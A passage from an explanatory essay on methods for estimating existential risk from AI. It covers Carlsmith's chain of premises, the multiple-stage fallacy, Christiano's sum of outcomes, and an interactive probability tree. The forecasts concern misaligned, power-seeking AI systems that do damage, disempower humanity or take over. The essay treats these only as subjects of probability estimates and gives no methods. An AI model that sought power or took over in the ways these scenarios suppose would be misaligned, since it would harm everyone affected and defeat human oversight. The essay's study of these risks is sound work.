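| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
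| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | | 70% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 2% | 2% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimate 2% but expect different futures. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070, but thinks misaligned ones would almost certainly do great damage. The anonymous reviewer is nearly sure that people will be able to build them, but expects early warnings to prevent the worst failures. This is an example of Ngo's worry about matching numbers. Readers can see the disagreement only because both reviewers split up their estimates.

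Several of Carlsmith's critics raised the multiple stage fallacy, as Shapira did with Adelstein's chain. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the chance of passing all six about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

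Yudkowsky thinks several mistakes produce these low totals. The most important is failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance that pessimists about AI are right. Each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance if the pessimists are right and a 10% chance if they're wrong. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, so multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the pessimists are probably right, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36%, almost three times as high.

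Multiplying the probabilities along a chain of steps also leaves out disasters that skip a step. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his own figures is a lower bound for this reason, though he would add only one or two percentage points.

People tend to choose moderate probabilities for each step, so a longer chain gives a lower overall probability. At 50% each, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms makes a similar objection to Adelstein's five-step chain. He thinks that by Adelstein's own standards, Adelstein's view should be closer to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a 10% risk by 2100.

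Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he had chosen the figures to be consistent with his longer chain, so this is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Most of the gap between their estimates therefore comes from their beliefs about AI.

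Soares also suggested listing the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive to 2070. If there are three and each has a 50% chance, humanity has a 12.5% chance of surviving and an 87.5% chance of disaster. Choosing moderate numbers for each step can make disaster look very likely or very unlikely, depending on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Carlsmith replied that survival might not require everything on such a list. For example, even a mediocre research community might solve alignment if it turned out to be easy.

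He also argued that a prediction that isn't broken into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true. Some evidence supports this. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance of several events all happening, because they start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. In a comment on Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forecaster said that good forecasters often break questions into steps, partly because people overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

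Splitting a prediction into steps is valid in itself, but the result is only as good as the conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for his premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

### What can go wrong with a sum

Christiano's total is less exposed to this problem because he added the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, and a sum can't have a larger percentage error than its least accurate part. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities, so their errors compound. If his first five were each a fifth higher, his total would rise from 5% to 13%. If all four parts of Christiano's 46% were a fifth higher, his total would rise only to 55%.

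A sum can instead come out too high. Suppose someone lists ten mutually exclusive ways to ruin the future, each with a true probability of 1%, but gives each one 5% because any lower figure would sound overconfident. The total would be 50% instead of 10%. The forecaster who defended Carlsmith's method also warned that people may list several paths to an outcome, find each one fairly plausible and conclude too quickly that the outcome is very likely.

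Christiano added only four parts, which limits the problem, but a third of his total comes from the 15% he gave to ruin of some other kind. However, Kahneman also reported that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Someone who guessed the total directly might therefore go too low, and listing the possibilities could help correct this.

Even when the probabilities of separate outcomes are added, each outcome still depends on a chain of events. For human-built AI to take over, people have to build a capable enough system, fail to align it and fail to stop it. Christiano gave a single estimate of 15% for all three together. This avoids multiplying three uncertain numbers, but it gives critics no estimates for the individual steps to dispute.

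### A tree with adjustable probabilities

A probability tree uses both multiplication and addition. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues introduced their interactive tree in May 2026 in *We made a map of the doom debate*. A user picks a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree divides possible worlds into those where AI makes the danger more likely and those where it doesn't, and the user gives the chance of the danger in each group.

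A user might give a 60% chance that AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The total chance of catastrophe is then (0.6 × 30%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 20%. Further branches cover whether the danger comes mainly from one AI or from several and, if from one, whether that AI can model the danger and expects it to happen.

The branches at each level are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so adding another level doesn't automatically lower the total. If a user sets every value to 50%, the total is 50% however many branches there are. This avoids one cause of the multiple-stage fallacy, though users still have to get the conditional probabilities right.

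The website also calculates how much each answer affects the total. In the example above, raising the 30% by ten points would add six points to the total, compared with 2.5 for the same change to the 60%. The user should therefore spend more time on the 30%.

Two people can compare their trees to find the answers that account for most of their disagreement. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, one person gives a 15% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several AI systems, and the other gives 10%. If either adopted the other's answer, their totals would move closer by a little over two points. Agreeing on one answer can also widen the gap between totals. This happens when the person who is more pessimistic overall is the more hopeful one about a particular branch, and adopts the other's less hopeful answer.

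Users can also enter ranges. A worst-case setting moves every answer to the end of its range, much like the test of Christiano's figures above. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend another setting, which varies the answers independently. But someone who underestimates the danger from one AI probably underestimates the danger from several too, so the resulting ranges may be too narrow.

Building the tree was somewhat useful in itself. The team had not thought much about a powerful and otherwise aligned AI causing a catastrophe by mistake, and after building the tree they considered it significantly more likely.

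The tree is less useful for producing an outcome breakdown like Christiano's. It divides futures mainly by how the danger arises, and users choose one outcome at a time. They could fill it in for existential catastrophe and again for everyone dying, but switching outcomes changes only the wording. Nothing in the team's description suggests that the site would stop someone from rating extinction as more likely than existential catastrophe, even though it can't be. A second post titled *We made a map of the doom debate* also puts an AI that dominates humans in the same branch as an AI that gives one rogue country dangerous weapons. Christiano would count only the first as a takeover.

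The site includes ready-made trees for prominent people, but these are AI-generated guesses based on public statements, and the people have not endorsed them. A user who disagrees with one of these trees may have found only a mistake by the AI.

*Are we locked into P(doom)*, written by one member of the project, argues that the whole approach is premature because probabilities mean little until people agree on definitions, such as whether an AI that is indifferent to humans counts as misaligned. It proposes defining doom as AI making dangerous conditions worse faster than society can correct them. Its formula multiplies the probabilities that the conditions can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that correction can't keep up. As written, the formula doesn't make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier ones, although a more powerful AI would presumably be harder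 to correct. It could also count a crisis as doom even if the crisis outpaced society's corrections for only a year and then ended.

Several readers of the original post wanted different branches. One thought it was basically irrelevant whether an AI could model an existential catastrophe, and wanted to know how fast AI would improve and whether current alignment methods would keep working. Another cared most about whether governments would sign a strong treaty banning dangerous AI. Herrington replied to one critic that some parts of any shared structure would be meaningless to some people and essential to others. If two people disagree only about the treaty, they will give different chances of catastrophe in several branches of the tree, and will have to work out for themselves that the treaty is the reason.
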